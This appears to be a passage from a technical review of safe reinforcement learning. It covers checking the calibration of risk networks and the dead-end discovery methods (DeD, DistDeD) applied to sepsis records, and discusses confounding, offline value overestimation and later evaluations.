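The tests assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. Otherwise, the network would learn the rules' mistakes. The network also predicts safety only until the option ends, so an option that safely reaches a crossing gets a high rating even if every road from there is dangerous.

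### Checking calibration

A risk network is calibrated if, among all the actions to which it assigns a 5% risk, about 5% lead to failure. To check this, a tester runs new episodes that the network has not trained on, groups the decisions by estimated risk and counts the failures that follow. An invented result might look like this:

| Estimated risk | Decisions | Expected failures | Actual failures |
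|---|---|---|---|
| about 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 12 |
| about 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 98 |
| about 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 205 |

The risk estimates are fairly accurate on average, but actions with an estimated risk of 5% fail almost 10% of the time. An agent with a 5% risk limit would therefore take about twice the intended risk on these actions.

The test has to match what the network predicts. If the network estimates risk for an agent that acts as safely as possible after the tested action, the agent has to act that way in the test. If the network discounts risk, the tester has to discount the observed failures in the same way. Decisions from the same episode often share an outcome, so the tester should use only one per episode or account for the correlation. Measuring a 5% risk to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent decisions.

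Testing blocked actions is harder because someone has to let the agent take them. This is possible in a simulator, but on a real robot a tester can normally check only actions whose estimated risk is below the limit. Risk estimates that are too high may therefore go unnoticed.

If the outputs are consistently too low or too high, the designer can convert them using the observed failure rates, then check the result on further episodes. In the table, the 5% limit would correspond to an output between 1% and 5%. This conversion can correct a general distortion, such as one caused by extra sampling, but not errors that differ between states with the same output. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* compared SQRL's estimates with exact solutions for a simple braking problem. SQRL identified most of the safe states correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the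 chosen threshold.

A test of a risk network should measure both its calibration and how well it separates safe actions from dangerous ones. If 5% of all actions lead to failure, a network that always outputs 5% is perfectly calibrated but assigns the same risk to every action. For SafeDQN, recall and precision measured this separation.

### When the environment changes

A calibrated network can become inaccurate when the environment changes. If the short route's floor gets wetter and its risk rises from 10% to 12%, the network still outputs 10% until it has learned from new falls. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a mild change of this kind by increasing the friction under the four-legged robot's feet after practice. SQRL still worked, but a larger change could violate the assumption that practice covers the real task.

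Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. Their ensemble's predictions varied more in unfamiliar situations, and the combined safety estimate fell before failures. The robot completed more episodes with this risk network than with ordinary PPO or a filter that predicted only one step ahead. Predicting failures up to half a second ahead worked best. With a horizon of one second, the network was harder to train and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground.

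Disagreement in an ensemble can warn of unfamiliar inputs, but it can't reveal a change that the sensors don't register, such as a worn brake. A program can check for such changes by comparing the number of failures with the number predicted. If the agent makes 200 independent decisions with an estimated risk of 2% each, it should fail about four times. If the estimates were right, the chance of twelve or more failures would be less than one in a thousand. This check gives a clear warning only after several failures.

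Old failures can also slow adaptation. If the floor dries and the short route's risk drops from 10% to 2%, a buffer that preserves every old fall keeps the estimated risk high. If the risk limit is 5%, the robot keeps avoiding the short route. The designer can delete old failures or allow occasional supervised trips, but deleting them brings back the risk of forgetting.

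## Two value networks applied to hospital records

A program that learns to treat patients can't experiment with dangerous treatments. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, therefore trained two value networks on past hospital records alone, without collecting new experience. This is called offline reinforcement learning.

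Dead-end discovery (DeD) looks for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. Finding the best one requires knowing how every alternative turns out, which hospital records don't show. But the records may contain enough cases to show that a certain treatment often ends badly.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state in which the bad outcome is certain to follow, whatever the agent does. It can begin long before that outcome. For example, a patient may live for hours in a state from which no treatment leads to recovery.

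Fatemi and colleagues define two decision problems with the same states, treatments and transition probabilities. In the first, the reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither uses discounting. Q_D and Q_R are the optimal action values in the first and second problems, respectively.

The negative of Q_D estimates the patient's risk of death after a treatment, assuming every later treatment is the best one for avoiding death. If a treatment has a Q_D of −0.3, the patient has at least a 30% chance of dying, whatever treatments follow.

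The best Q_D in a state is −1 if and only if the state is a dead end:

- From a dead end, every possible course of events ends in death and returns −1, so every treatment has a value of −1.
- No course of events can return less than −1. If even the best treatment has a value of −1, all the others do too. An average of −1 is possible only if every course returns −1, so death follows whatever the doctors do.

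In other states, −Q_D is the sum of three probabilities. Suppose a treatment kills the patient immediately with probability 10% and leads to a dead end with probability 30%. In the remaining 60% of cases, the patient reaches a state in which even the best care leaves a 20% risk of death. Then −Q_D = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

If every hospital stay ends in either death or recovery, the lowest possible probability of death and the highest possible probability of recovery add up to 1, so Q_R = 1 + Q_D. If both networks gave exact values, the second would add no information. Both only give estimates, so Fatemi and colleagues use the second to confirm the first.

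### A cap on the probability of an action

DeD's rule for a policy that chooses at random is

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing treatment a in state s. If Q_D = −0.8, the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. The chance that it chooses this treatment and the patient then immediately dies or enters a dead end is at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. For any single treatment, this product is highest at Q_D = −0.5, where it is 25%. A treatment that always leads to a dead end has a cap of 0.

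Fatemi and colleagues prove that if a treatment leads directly to death or a dead end with probability λ or more, the cap keeps the probability of choosing it at or below 1 − λ. The cap can be stricter because −Q_D also includes deaths that happen later despite the best care. In the example with −Q_D = 0.52, the direct risk is 40%, so 1 − λ is 60%, but the cap is 48%.

A yes-or-no mask treats the same risks differently:

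| Risk (−Q_D) | Cap on the action's probability | Mask with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 96% | always permitted |
| 0.30 | 70% | blocked |
| 0.80 | 20% | blocked |
| 1.00 | 0% | blocked |

The cap is lenient towards moderate risks: it lets a policy choose a treatment with a 30% risk 70% of the time, even if a harmless alternative exists. But an ordinary DQN chooses its best action with probability 1, so the cap forbids it any action with a risk above 0. In a state where all treatments are dangerous, the caps may add up to less than 100%. For example, if there are only two treatments, both at −0.8, the caps add up to 40%, and no policy can satisfy them.

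### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues applied DeD to sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 (9.6%) died. The program divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and one of 25 treatments. The treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

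A single set of measurements doesn't show the patient's history, so a third network compressed the measurements and treatments up to the current step into 64 numbers, which served as the state. Fatemi and colleagues trained this network to predict the next measurements from the state and the current treatment.

The two value networks were small, with a hidden layer of 64 units and one output for each treatment. They learned with Double DQN from the records of 75% of the patients. Each batch contained 62 ordinary transitions and two extra ones in which a patient died. If a stay lasts 15 steps on average, the extra transitions make deaths about six times as common in the batches as in the records. Without a correction, this oversampling makes the estimated risks too high.

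The program raised a red flag when Q_D was at or below −0.25 and Q_R was at or below 0.75. For a yellow flag, the thresholds were −0.15 and 0.85. The program used a treatment's own values to flag that treatment, and the median values over all 25 treatments to flag a patient's state. The table shows the share of test patients with a flagged state at different times before the end of their records. The yellow columns appear to leave out patients with a red flag.

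| Hours before the end | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors, but about 60% of the patients who died still had no flag four hours before death.

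The survivors' percentages also understate the false alarms, because each row covers only one moment of a stay. Fatemi and colleagues separately examined patients whose first flag, red or yellow, came at least 24 hours into the record and at least 16 hours before its end. Of these 151 patients, 77 survived.

Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as an exact dead end, where death is certain. A Q_D of −0.25 corresponds to a 25% risk of death with the best care. A low median doesn't rule out a good treatment either, since up to twelve of the 25 treatments could have much better values. The team chose the median because the highest value is more likely to contain a large estimation error.

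### Why the records may mislead

The study reports that about 12% of the treatments given to patients who died were harmful 24 hours before death, based on the share of treatments with a red flag. In a dead end, every treatment has a low value, including the best one, and 10.6% of these patients were in a flagged state at that point. Many of the flagged treatments may therefore have had no better alternative.

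Some evidence suggests that better options existed. Before the first flag, the treatments patients received had clearly lower estimated values than the best five of the 25. The values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that these treatments may have contributed to the decline. The doctors may also have seen the patients getting worse and responded with more treatment.

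The networks can't distinguish these explanations if the doctors acted on something that the data leave out, such as the look of a patient's skin. This problem is called confounding. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but half of them look worse to the doctor. Without a drug, 40% of those who look worse would die, and 10% of the others. The drug lowers every patient's risk by a quarter, and the doctor gives it only to those who look worse:

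| Group | Treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Looks worse | drug | 30% |
| Looks better | no drug | 10% |

A network whose inputs don't distinguish the groups learns a risk of 0.30 with the drug and 0.10 without it. It would flag a drug that helps everyone, and more records of the same kind would make its estimates more precise without correcting them.

Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different, because their estimated values and organ failure scores were very similar before the decline. This similarity rules out large differences in what the hospital measured, but the two groups could still have differed in ways it didn't measure.

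Whether a record ends in death depends partly on human decisions, such as doctors disconnecting life support or a patient asking to stop treatment. The paper includes clinical notes for three patients who died, and all three sets include a plan or proposal to give only comfort care. If doctors stop treating patients they consider hopeless, those patients die, and the network learns that such states are dead ends. Using the flags to withhold treatment would strengthen this effect, and Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use them that way.

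Even a correctly recorded outcome is weak evidence about a single treatment. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which turns sepsis records into a standard test problem, states that after a patient dies, clinicians generally cannot tell which changes in treatment would have saved the patient.

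*How Consistent are Clinicians?* tested whether information about treatments helps a model predict changes in the severity of sepsis. In preliminary results, adding this information made no significant difference. A network trained on such data may therefore predict deaths quite well from the patient's condition while learning almost nothing about what the treatments do. This matters more when the network is used to advise against a particular drug than when it is used as an alarm to call a doctor.

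No trial has tested DeD's advice in patients. Fatemi and colleagues didn't test DeD on another hospital's data or ask doctors to review the treatments it flagged.

### Actions missing from the data

A DQN has a further problem with fixed data, even without confounding. Its training target uses the highest estimated value among all actions, including those nobody took in the next state. For those actions, the network's output is a guess based on other states.

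Suppose doctors always gave treatment A in a certain state, and the network correctly estimates treatment A's Q_D there at −0.30. The network had no training examples of treatment B in that state and happens to output −0.02 for it. The target for the previous step uses −0.02, so a patient on the way to this state appears almost safe. An agent that could act would try B, see the result and correct the estimate. With fixed records, the error remains, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

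Overestimated values make both networks too optimistic, since a higher Q_D means a lower risk of death and a higher Q_R means a better chance of recovery. Because both err in the same direction, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent estimates. Fatemi and colleagues expected this error to cause fewer false alarms and more missed alarms. Limiting Q_D to the range from −1 to 0 excludes impossible values, but an overestimate such as −0.02 can still fall within that range.

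Conservative offline methods make the program distrust such guesses. Some limit how far the learned policy may depart from what the records show. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a penalty to the loss. In its common form, this is

β × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions, and β sets the strength. Reducing the penalty lowers the values of all actions, especially the highest, and raises the value of the recorded one. In the example, it pushes B down from −0.02, while the ordinary loss keeps A close to its observed outcomes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' deliberately high risk estimates for exploration work in a similar way.

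CQL's penalty can make a treatment look dangerous merely because doctors rarely used it. CQL also doesn't remove confounding. In the drug example, the records contain plenty of cases with and without the drug, so the penalty doesn't correct the misleading difference between them.

### Earlier warnings from a distribution

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) added the CQL penalty to DeD and replaced each value network with an implicit quantile network. This version, DistDeD, compares the thresholds with the CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction α of returns.

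The DistDeD study used hourly records of 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as the older MIMIC-III and covers some of the same years, so it is not an independent check. On average, DistDeD gave warnings about 10 hours earlier than DeD.

This lead may come at least partly from a more sensitive alarm. Each return in the first problem is either −1 or 0, so when the risk of death is 5%, the average of the worst tenth of returns is −0.5. In a preliminary test in a grid world, Killian and colleagues used a threshold of −0.5 with α = 0.1 for DistDeD and a threshold of −0.15 for DeD. With exact estimates, DistDeD would raise the alarm at a 5% risk of death and DeD at 15%. DistDeD warned three steps earlier than DeD in that test. In the hospital data, its flags also came earlier for patients who survived.

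The area under the ROC curve (AUC) gives a fairer comparison because it covers all possible thresholds. It measures how well a method separates patients who died from survivors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| | Double DQN | Quantile network |
|---|---|---|
| Without the CQL penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| With the CQL penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement. Using both had a small further advantage, but it is uncertain because only 167 patients in the test group died. The comparison also doesn't show whether DistDeD is better than an ordinary statistical model that predicts death. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

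### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of related methods on intensive care data are relevant to the same weaknesses. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimated how patients in MIMIC-III would fare if they always or never received intravenous fluid, using a score that is lower when patients have less organ failure.

| Policy | Usual estimate (95% interval) | Allowing for hidden treatments (95% interval) |
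|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The usual estimate shows no clear difference, but the estimate that allows for treatments missing from the data clearly favours fluid. Neither comes from a trial, so the comparison mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about the records.

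Checking a policy against old records is also difficult. *EHR-MPC* (2026) warns that the usual estimates become unreliable when a policy departs from what doctors did. If doctors chose the recommended treatment 10% of the time at each step, only one stay in 100,000 would match the policy for five steps in a row. Testing the policy on a simulated patient avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

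*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) calculated best and worst cases over all possible policies in the ICU-Sepsis test problem. Q_D estimates the best case for avoiding death, which a program can compute here without a neural network. Treatment could change one of the risks examined by about 21 percentage points, but no policy could eliminate that risk. These figures describe the test problem, and the paper draws no medical conclusions from them.

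What a network learns also depends on the definition of recovery. DeD counted discharge from intensive care as recovery and recorded a death only if it came within 48 hours of the last observation. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) estimated that discharging patients earlier would lower deaths in intensive care from 6.2% to 3.6% but raise deaths after discharge from 12.9% to 14.4%. A network trained only on what happened in intensive care would account for the first change but not for most of the second.

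Models can also lose accuracy in a new setting. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, examined this problem in the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis model developed for intensive care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) applied two treatment models to MIMIC-IV without retraining them. On a measure of unwanted sensitivity, the model that relied on correlations with past treatments scored 0.10 and the one based on the patient's physical condition scored 0.01, a wider gap than on the original data.
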